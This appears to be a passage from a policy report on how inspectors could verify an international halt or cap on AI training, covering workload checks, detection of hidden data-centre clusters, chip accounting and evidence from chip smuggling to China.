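Instead of measuring a site from outside, inspectors can check the operator's account of what the chips did. The operator logs every job, and inspectors rerun a random sample of them and compare the results. The sample can be small. If 1 percent of the entries are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one, whether the log has a million entries or a billion. If only 0.1 percent are false, inspectors need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance.

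Rerunning jobs is more intrusive than measuring electricity, because somebody has to handle the operator's models and users' requests. Scher and Thiergart propose doing it in a data centre that both sides trust, and admit that this is a tall order. A 2026 working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, tries to avoid the need for so much trust. Its procedure has three steps:

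1. Devices on the network cables capture evidence of the work, and the operator commits to a record of it that nobody can later change unnoticed. The operator keeps the readable version.
2. Inspectors later pick a random part of the record, and the operator has to submit the readable version to a secure computer system.
3. The system checks it and gives the inspectors an answer in a format that both sides have agreed in advance, and nothing else.

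The record would show which hardware ran each pass through a model, and when. Inspectors could use it to tell inference from training, or to confirm that a site ran only approved models. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a complete system that relies on repeated recomputation, cross-checks and physical monitoring to guard against cheating by either side. The parts of this system are at different stages of development.

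Cryptographic proofs might eventually replace the recomputation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system the company developed with academic and other partners. A provider first commits to a particular model and can then prove mathematically that a given response came from it. This type of proof can keep the model's weights secret, which would make it much less intrusive than handing over the model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

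Proofs and recomputation both verify only the work that an operator declares. A company could prove that every answer it sent to users came from an approved model, and inspectors would still not know what the rest of its chips were doing.

Inspectors would therefore also have to account for the chips' time. They would start with the total chip-hours available at the site, subtract those they had verified, and check whether the remainder was enough for a violation. Scher and Thiergart warn that this argument is not simple to make for most ways of classifying work. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* finds that existing prototypes leave enough computation unverified for secret training to remain feasible, and lists methods that account for more than 95 percent of computation among the possible remedies.

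Another check is to wipe the chips' memory regularly, which would disrupt training much more than inference. A training run has to build on its earlier results, whereas a chip can usually discard a user's request soon after answering it. Wiping would interrupt the operator's work, but inspectors wouldn't need to read what they erased. The working paper includes memory wiping among its safeguards and links to a first test of it by Amodo, one of the groups developing this kind of equipment.

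On-chip mechanisms would in theory let inspectors do much of this remotely. In one design, called FlexHEG, a secure processor sits beside the AI chip, takes snapshots of its memory and controls which other chips it can communicate with. Tampering with the enclosure may destroy the chip. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

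Scher and colleagues were more cautious a year later. They expected ideal mechanisms, able to withstand a capable state trying to cheat in secret, to take two to five years to develop, although less secure versions might be available within months. They also knew of no significant progress since the original estimate, made more than a year earlier. If the mechanisms worked, they would reduce the need for visits. But the draft agreement also raises the possibility of letting the United States and China disable chips remotely, and an army might object to that more strongly than to inspections.

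Another possibility is to build chips that cannot train models. Companies such as Groq already sell chips specialised for inference. MIRI thinks these would probably be inefficient for the initial training of a large model, but a determined state might manage to use them anyway. It wants manufacturers to design chips to prevent training, which would help with future data centres more than with existing ones.

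None of these methods is enough alone. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, treat human oversight, proofs and monitoring infrastructure as complementary. They add that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further testing. Inspectors could visit a site immediately, and a technician could install slower links fairly soon, but no system yet exists that can account for nearly everything the chips do and withstand a state's efforts to deceive it.

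### The same site under a halt and under a cap

A training-only halt is much harder to verify than a shutdown, but it still has advantages over a cap. Suppose a declared site has 100,000 chips and inspectors can use any of these methods.

| What inspectors deal with | Training-only halt | Cap that allows training at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Links between groups of machines | Inspectors can keep them slow | Large lawful runs need fast links |
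| Chip memory | Inspectors can wipe it regularly | Lawful runs must be able to save their progress |
| Approved models | A fixed list of existing models | A list that grows with every lawful run |
| Clear evidence of training | Proves a violation | Proves nothing until the total passes the limit |
| Records of past computation | Useful for accounting | Essential for calculating each model's total |

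The first two rows matter most because their methods physically obstruct training. Inspectors can use these methods at a site where nobody has a legitimate reason to train, but under a cap they would interfere with lawful work. A halt would therefore let inspectors rely less on interpreting measurements.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, takes a similar view of the technical problem. She calls checking that training stays below a FLOP limit "arguably more technically demanding" than checking that chips only run permitted models. But she warns against putting most technical and political effort into the easier task, and points out that training verification would allow some training to continue.

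To enforce a rule of "no run above X", inspectors must work out which computation belongs to the same run. Suppose the cap is 10^27 FLOP and five sites each perform 3 × 10^26 FLOP of training. If they are training five separate models, every run is well below the cap. If they are all training one model, the total is 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP and the developer has broken the rule. An inspector at any one site might see the same thing in both cases. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to know where each model came from, add up computation possibly done months earlier, and compare records from different sites and perhaps different countries. Under a training-only halt, the inspector at the first site would already have found a violation.

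But inspectors can tolerate much larger gaps in their accounting under a cap than under a halt. The next table shows how long the unaccounted chips at the 100,000-chip site, running at half speed, would take to reach three limits.

| Share of chip time unaccounted for | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 hours | 4.6 days | 13 years |
| 1% | 2.3 days | 23 days | 63 years |
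| 0.1% | 23 days | 7.6 months | 630 years |
| 0.01% | 7.6 months | 6.3 years | 6,300 years |

If inspectors could account for 95 percent of the chips' time, they could be confident that this site alone wasn't breaking a cap of 10^27, but not at all confident that it was respecting the MIRI draft's post-training limit. To rule out a 10^23 run spread over a whole year, they would have to account for all but about six of the 100,000 chips. No published research comes close to showing that this is possible at a working data centre whose owner wants to cheat.

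This comparison somewhat overstates the cap's advantage, since a laxer rule always has fewer breaches to miss. Also, if 100 sites of this size each had 5 percent of their chip time unaccounted for, and the owners could combine it, they would reach 10^27 FLOP in 46 days. To rule that out, an inspector would need much better accounting at every site, or links between sites slow enough to stop them from working together.

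In practice, a training-only halt would probably still allow some training. The MIRI draft would exempt small runs and let its technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Every exception would give some site a lawful reason to train. The simplest solution would be to confine the exceptions to a few sites and forbid training everywhere else, so that inspectors at an ordinary data centre could still treat any training as a violation.

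The same solution would work for a cap. States could license a small number of training centres and require all other large sites to do only inference. Most inspectors would then perform the same checks under either agreement, and only those at the licensed centres would have to measure the size of training runs. Lui reports that one plan, AI 2040, begins with inference-only verification and moves on to verified training later. Under this design, the difference between a training-only halt and a cap depends mostly on how many training centres there are and how well inspectors can watch them.

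Both a halt and a cap would be harder to verify if inspectors also had to judge what people were using existing models for. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025, they didn't think existing models were obviously capable enough for this to matter much. If that has changed, a site could pass every check for training even though its models were helping to design new ones.

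### Switching off until the tools are ready

A government that wanted to stop training immediately would have to act before most of these tools were ready. David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres restart. David is a blogger who says he is not an expert, but specialists have reached similar conclusions. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan for slowing AI, short of shutting off the chips, depends on verified accounts of how companies use their computing power.

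Scher and colleagues are slightly more open to letting data centres keep running. They think current technology for remote monitoring probably has security flaws that owners could exploit, so states would need either continuous on-site monitoring or a shutdown until the technology matures. Continuous monitoring might be enough for a government that mainly wanted to prevent very large runs, but relying on it would be much riskier for one that wanted to prevent a post-training run of 10^23 FLOP.

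Researchers disagree somewhat about how long the wait would be. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) think workable approaches already exist and near-term research could reduce their cost and the security concerns. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined still needed years of research and development. Both views could be right, since a method can work in principle long before two hostile governments are willing to rely on it.

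States could reopen data centres in stages, starting with commercial sites that need only slow outside links and keeping the others off until inspectors had a reliable way to check them. Military and intelligence sites might have to wait longest, because the MIRI draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities and rely more on automated monitoring, which is the least ready part of the system.

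## How small a hidden cluster can be found, and what could it train?

A country could pass every check at its declared data centres while training a forbidden model at an undeclared one. A shutdown, a training-only halt and a cap all have this weakness. How much it matters depends on the size of the hidden site, since a larger site trains a model faster but is easier to find.

Assuming the owner isn't trying to conceal the site, Koopmanschap and Barten put the detection limit, the size below which inspectors are unlikely to find it, at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They asked at what size each clue that can reveal a data centre stops being useful.

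### How the clues fade

The best clue is the cooling equipment, much of which stands outdoors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, uses satellite images to identify a data centre's type of cooling and count the units and fans. From these it estimates how much power the computers use. Counting fans requires images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. Coarser images are free and frequent, and show when a builder clears land or finishes a roof.

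A site with 10,000 chips needs large water-cooled chillers or an array of cooling towers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The building can be only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of tall towers beside such a small building would look odd.

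The owner of a 1,000-chip cluster can cool it with the same air-cooled chillers that hospitals and supermarkets use. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Drones and aircraft would take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures would show the same unremarkable equipment, and a country can close its airspace to such flights.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling | Other places with similar power use | Known data centres at least this large, worldwide |
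|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large water-cooled plant | Aluminium smelters, desalination plants | No estimate |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Paper mills, chip factories, cryptocurrency mines | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size American businesses | 10,000 to 30,000 |

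Electricity records can also help find a hidden cluster, because a data centre, unlike an office, draws nearly the same power day and night. But so do many factories, and the US government has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines, some of which use far more than 10 megawatts. A steady load of that size would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove that a site was training AI. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining electricity records with overhead imagery, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of power.

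At 100,000 chips, the electricity supply is visible too. Scher and colleagues point out that sites with very large loads need transmission lines that show up even in public satellite images. They suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has secretly converted one into a data centre.

Construction workers, technicians and suppliers can also reveal a site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips, so there are more suppliers to ask. Researchers disagree about whether such sources still help with small sites. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for international verification at every size down to 16 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect little information from small sites, because they employ fewer people and attract less attention. Koopmanschap and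 Barten are probably right about a single container of 100 chips, which a few trusted staff could run.

### How good is the evidence for 10,000?

The figure is based mainly on a program, published in 2025 by the researcher Joshua Clymer, that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

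Four misses are weak evidence, because a program that recognises half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the smallest cluster the program can recognise could be 4,000 chips as easily as 10,000.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study is enough to show that detection is possible at 10,000 chips, but doesn't establish the smallest site anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in the public research. Scher and colleagues also think agencies could probably locate sites of around 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult. These estimates are informed judgement rather than test results, so they add only a little support.

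The limit also depends more on megawatts than on the number of chips, because heat and power use reveal the site. Koopmanschap and Barten allow 1 kilowatt for each H100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so a 10-megawatt site would hold about 7,700. The same paper reports that chips' performance per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 each year. A 10-megawatt site filled with chips two years newer could therefore do about two and a half times as much work and look the same from outside.

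### When the owner hides it

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner actively concealing a site could hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They call this range very uncertain and the subject under-investigated.

A determined state could generate its own electricity, so that no utility would have a record of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, which would be enough for 100,000 H100s. The state could also build underground. Foreign analysts might notice the digging, but they couldn't necessarily tell a data centre from any other tunnel. Seismic sensors can pick up the vibration of cooling equipment, but they have to be nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching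 a country.

But hiding a large site takes time. Scher and colleagues point out that burying the power lines would itself be a long construction project visible to satellites. They also think large secret state-run AI facilities probably didn't exist in 2025, though they expect this could change as governments recognise what is at stake.

In *Is a pause enforceable*, a forum post announcing their paper, Koopmanschap and Barten say that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, though concealment may raise this figure. A reader replied by quoting the pair's own warning that a hidden cluster of even 100,000 can't be ruled out with full confidence. The reader was right to stress this, because the 10,000 figure suits a company or university that simply hasn't registered its chips, while the United States and China would mainly worry about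 each other cheating on purpose.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Inspectors can also start from chip production. If they know how many chips manufacturers have made and how many are at declared sites, the difference is the most that anyone could be hiding.

Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million have a known owner. (These are probably H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI elsewhere treats 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3 percent of the world's stock.) Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese buyers and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Many of these owners are ordinary organizations, and Epoch AI lists small cloud companies, state-backed projects, businesses and national laboratories among them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would reduce the number of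 unaccounted-for chips to around a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

The bound isn't very reassuring. A million chips in one place would use about a gigawatt of power and be almost impossible to hide, but they could instead be split among 100 sites of 10,000 each. To rule out even one site of that size by counting chips, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.95 percent of the world's AI chips. The count also excludes gaming processors and other ordinary chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave for later research.

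It is much easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. Epoch AI has located data centres that hold only about 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips, although it looked only for large sites and used public sources. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to find and that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up. A government could find more by demanding sales records and building permits. But a foreign inspector would have to get many of those documents from the government under suspicion, and Koopmanschap and Barten didn't examine how the two countries would check each other's efforts.

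Smuggling to China gives some idea of how many chips can go missing. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, so more than half of the central estimate is smuggling that nobody has publicly identified.

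The same evidence shows how records can reveal missing chips. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, one Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia recorded the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the cloud company's sites. Customs data show a larger discrepancy. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Neither discrepancy proves smuggling, but inspectors could use both as starting points.

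Fewer chips should go untracked under an AI agreement than under the export controls, because the agreement would have a register, inspectors and, ideally, the Chinese government's help. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so many of them may be in ordinary data centres that Beijing could easily declare. The United States still couldn't be certain that Beijing had declared them all.

### What a hidden site could train

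The table below shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would take to reach four legal limits. The first two are the MIRI draft's limits on post-training and new models, respectively. The times are based on each H100 performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 40 percent of full speed. This is lower than the 50 percent used so far because a makeshift secret site would probably run less smoothly than a commercial one.

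| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 16 | 6 months | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |

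A hidden site at the estimated detection limit could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in about 12 days, and a forbidden post-training run in one working day.

Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic. They assume that the violator uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers assumed here, and keeps the chips working at half that higher speed. Every time in the table would then be 2.5 times shorter, and 16 chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP instead of five.

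A small site can make up for its size by running longer, so the detection limit doesn't correspond to a fixed size of training run. Suppose inspectors always find sites above 10,000 chips but take a year to find one of exactly that size. In that year the site could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If concealment raised the detection limit to 100,000 chips, a site of that size could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year.

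### Why a lower legal limit is harder to enforce

Lowering the legal limit doesn't make a small data centre any easier to see. Under the MIRI draft's limit, a site with between 79 and 10,000 chips could complete a forbidden run within a year and probably escape notice. Many of those sites would look like a supermarket or a small hotel. Under a limit of 10^27, the smallest site that could break the rule within a year would have about 79,000 chips, or eight times the detection limit of 10,000. Inspectors could therefore find most of the sites able to break a high cap, but would probably miss many of those able to break a near-zero limit.

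A high cap would lose much of this advantage against a state that hides its sites well. A site of 79,000 chips is within the size range that Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out under active concealment. If the cap has to be verified with confidence against such a state, even 10^27 FLOP may be slightly too low.

The proposals for high caps would also require inspectors to find small sites. Aguirre would license clusters of about 1,000 H100s or more, and *A Narrow Path* would license those of about 100 or more. Both thresholds are well below the detection limit, so inspectors would miss some of these clusters. The consequences would be less serious, though, because an unlicensed cluster of 1,000 chips would need 79 years to exceed either plan's training cap.

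A strict rule has more undetected violations, but its defenders can reply that the need to hide limits the size of each one. A violator who is afraid to use more than 10,000 chips can't train the largest models quickly. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a company could openly do a training run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP with as many chips as it liked. Under a halt, the same run on 10,000 hidden chips would take about seven years.

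This reply is strongest for very large runs and weak for runs of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, which a hidden site could finish before inspectors had much chance to find the site.

### Shrinking the hidden stock

A second reply is that the detection limit matters less if there are few chips left to hide. Scher and colleagues propose to locate the largest clusters first:

- On day 1, authorities begin monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors go to the major data centres to stop anyone removing chips.
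- By day 10, they have located the clusters above 1,000, mainly through sales records and interviews.
- By day 100, they are monitoring everything above 100 and moving the smaller clusters into secure facilities.
- By the end of the second year, they have found the remaining clusters above 16.

Ownership is concentrated enough for the first steps to cover most of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The last step looks much less certain. Countries' registers are due within 120 days, so the longer timetable suggests that Scher and colleagues expect to spend many months looking for chips that owners failed to declare. They also admit that a staged approach might give states more opportunities to hide chips. A site of 1,000 chips that stayed hidden until day 100 could have completed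 three runs of 10^24 FLOP.

Inspectors would also have to track new chips, because production is growing fast. Epoch AI reports that shipments of the AI chips Broadcom makes with Google doubled from the previous quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If half a percent of that quarter's shipments were diverted, they would supply a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. If inspectors can track every new chip to a declared site, though, they need to search only for chips that were already hidden when the agreement began. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so the hidden stock would gradually wear out.

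None of this requires a total halt, and the hidden stock would shrink the same way under a cap of 10^27 FLOP. Only a shutdown would also close the factories, since inference would probably still need new chips under a training-only halt.

### One run spread over many small sites

A violator with enough chips might divide them among many sites, each too small to attract attention. The MIRI draft always forbade this, but its original definition of a cluster made the ban hard to enforce, because the owner of a small site could deny that it was part of anything larger.

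MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a revised definition that counts a cluster's memory as well as its speed. It estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a very large model in this way and requires five times as many sites. The violator would then need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. This partly answers the worry that small sites produce few informants, because the whole operation would involve many people, any of whom could report it.

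Random inspections would become more useful too. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) finds that the smaller each hidden site is, the more sites a violator needs for the same computation. Suppose a violator needs 79,000 chips to reach 10^27 FLOP in a year. The next table uses invented numbers of suspicious buildings and ignores the inefficiency of training across many sites.

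| Chips at each site | Hidden sites needed | Buildings that might contain one | Random visits for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 1,000 | About 310 |
| 1,000 | 79 | 10,000 | About 370 |
| 16 | About 5,000 | 1,000,000 | About 600 |

In this example, dividing the chips among 600 times as many sites only doubles the number of visits, even though there are 1,000 times as many buildings to choose from. Splitting up a very large run therefore does little to hide it from inspectors who can go anywhere. Splitting hides a small run much better. A violator who wanted only 10^24 FLOP in a year would need five sites of 16 chips, and inspectors choosing at random among a million buildings would have to visit about 450,000 of them for the same chance of success.

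Finding one of the smallest sites might not prove a violation either. A cluster of 16 H100s is legal under the MIRI draft, so inspectors would have to show that it was working with other clusters. MIRI thinks an inspection might turn up evidence linking one site to the rest of the network, but concedes that the violator could make those links difficult to trace.

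## Would a halt push more training into secret than a cap?

Critics think a halt would give more people a reason to use hidden clusters. A reader who replied to Krueger under *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* preferred mandatory safety testing because it would leave AI development to "visible commercial actors" and let outsiders see the results. Under a pause, the reader wrote, the work "will be done by rogue actors or in secret".

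The objection predates Krueger's essay and came up in a 2023 debate on pausing AI hosted by Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause would make things better or worse. One critic predicted that illegal laboratories would rent chips abroad to avoid detection, and that the researchers least concerned about safety would go to work for countries that hadn't paused.

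That critic assumed some countries would stay outside the pause, which is less of a worry if the United States and China both join and press others to follow. The participants also mostly had in mind a ban on models above a certain size, such as that of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Smaller models would have remained legal, so they were discussing what this report calls a cap. The fear of pushing AI development into secrecy therefore began as an objection to caps as well as halts.

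### Who would have something to hide

A low limit gives many more people a reason to train in secret, because only those who want a larger training run than the rule allows have something to hide. By mid-2025, dozens of models had exceeded the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, whereas none had reached 10^27 FLOP as of March 2025.

A low limit is also much cheaper to break. Scher and colleagues price H100s at about $31,000 each. At that price, the 79 chips needed to exceed the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP within a year would cost about $2.5 million, which a medium-sized company or a rich enthusiast could afford. The 79,000 chips needed to exceed the high cap of 10^27 FLOP in the same time would cost about $2.5 billion, which only governments and the largest companies could afford.

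Large companies would find it hard to train in secret because they need investors to pay for the chips, staff to run them and customers to buy the results. Under a halt, a company that offered a noticeably better model would have to explain where it came from. A cap makes that explanation easier, because a company could spend 3 × 10^27 FLOP on a model, report 9 × 10^26, and credit better algorithms for the improvement. A halt would therefore deter companies from secret training more than a cap would, unless they could profit from a model without showing it to anyone.

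A company can also work in the open and hide only the illegal part. In February 2026, a US official told Reuters that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules barred it from buying. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of this before releasing the model (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, Reuters, 2026). A company under a cap might similarly release a model but hide that its training exceeded the compute limit.

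The choice of rule matters most for small groups. A university laboratory with 100 chips can't come close to 10^27 FLOP, so under a high cap it would have no forbidden run to hide. Under the MIRI draft, it would have to move the chips to a monitored facility or hide them. Most laboratories would presumably obey, since academics gain little from a model they can't write about in a publication. But if 1,000 such groups existed and 1 percent refused, there would be ten secret clusters, each able to exceed 10^24 FLOP in under ten months.

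The same ten groups could have trained the same models openly under a high cap. In this example, the halt would have hidden ten dangerous models without adding any new ones. How much that matters depends on how much safer open development is. The reader who replied to Krueger thinks it is a lot safer, because testers can examine the models and developers have a reason to improve them.

### What chip smuggling shows about demand

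US export controls are the best evidence of what buyers do when a government restricts AI chips without banning them altogether. A large black market developed even though Chinese companies could use Chinese chips, rent advanced chips in other countries, or, for much of the time the controls were in place, buy weaker American ones.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Epoch AI has since estimated about 159,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025. By its central estimate, the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 would make up about a third of China's AI computing capacity. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, puts smuggled and remotely rented chips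 together at almost half. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) reports that some China experts take large-scale smuggling as a sign that Chinese chips are not good enough.

A 2025 rule change gives some support to the displacement objection. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with US export controls, and China imported almost $18 billion worth before the United States restricted it in April. Over the next three months, smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Epoch AI. Black-market demand then appeared to fall when the United States lifted the restriction in July.

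But Blackwell chips, which Chinese buyers wanted most, were also reaching the black market around the same time, so the H20 restriction may explain only part of the smuggling. And chips were smuggled in 2024 even though China could still import H20s legally. The H20s that China imported before the restriction were equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, not much more than Epoch AI's estimate for the chips smuggled in 2024 alone. If AI training works the same way, a cap would reduce the demand for secret training but not eliminate it.

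A US rule of 16 November prevents Chinese companies from renting large quantities of the AI chips they may not buy, and requires a licence for exports of AI chips to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia (McGuire, 2026, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). Smuggling might increase because the rule closes another legal route to these chips, though the licences should also make smuggling harder.

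This evidence is about secret purchases, which are easier to arrange than secret training. Buyers inside China have little need to hide their smuggled chips now. If China signed an agreement limiting training, they would have to hide the whole building where they keep the chips or persuade their government to help.

Governments may themselves buy on the black market. In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), an FBI official says he allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of the technology to the Chinese government. If prosecutors prove this, it will show that a major government used the black market even under a partial restriction.

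### How well investigators find missing chips

The largest prosecution so far shows how much hardware can be diverted before the public hears about it. In March 2026, the United States charged three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, with diverting servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as a front for Chinese customers, and that a shipping firm repacked them in unmarked boxes. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

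Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 141,000 H100-equivalents, so those few weeks' shipments came to roughly 29,000. That is nearly three times the number of chips in the smallest data centre inspectors could expect to find. The indictment became public about ten months later, by which time the diverted chips could have performed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 300 times the MIRI limit but less than a third of a 10^27 cap. Officials had suspected something earlier, though, and had held shipments to the front company.

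The defendants allegedly fooled auditors with thousands of dummy servers. Surveillance cameras recorded one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies before government inspectors visited.

This trick could be a particular problem for a shutdown. Inspectors at a working data centre can ask the operator to show that a server computes something, but when everything is supposed to be off, a dummy looks just like a real server. Inspectors would have to open some machines or switch them on briefly. If a tenth of the servers were fake, testing 29 at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Destroying the chips, as Krueger would prefer, would solve the problem permanently if inspectors first checked that the chips were real.

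Investigators can also find clues in the electricity supply. A firm in Bangkok reportedly received the Super Micro servers, and Grunewald points out that they would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when Thailand has only a few hundred. Anyone who compared the orders with the available electricity could have seen that something was wrong.

Shipping records seem to reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 diverted shipments worth only about $13.4 million, and says the true volume is almost certainly higher. Epoch AI assumes in its model that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all diverted chips, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. It based the figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody knows the rate for chips.

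Even a known discrepancy can be hard to resolve. In late 2025, Nvidia audited Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose sites seemed to be missing about 50,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of them at other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. But Grunewald cites reports that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate in December 2026, and McGuire concluded that the number of diverted chips was still unknown. Two rival governments could not safely wait a year for an answer if the missing chips might be training a forbidden model.

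The Super Micro case is one of several. In December 2025, US authorities announced that they had dismantled a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of chips, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 in connection with 130 servers, and called a manager at Nvidia the central figure.

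Black-market sellers have to attract customers, so they are easier to find than a secret government project would be. In 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters identified more than 70 distributors of restricted chips and spoke to 25 of them. Epoch AI notes that reporters find it much harder to learn about schemes that a buyer runs internally.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

A government can classify a training project, pay for it from a secret budget and threaten its staff with prison. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibited countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Critics of bans can point out that the Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, using all three of these methods to keep it secret.

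Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the mid-1970s that officially made civilian medicines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

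The Soviet case shows that a great power may publicly support a total ban while violating it on a huge scale. It is weaker evidence that the ban caused the cheating. The Soviet Union had developed biological weapons in secret for decades before 1972, so the convention did not turn an open programme into a hidden one. Genetic engineering also became possible in the 1970s and gave Soviet scientists new reasons to expand their work. No treaty allowed countries a limited number of biological weapons, so we cannot compare the ban with a cap.

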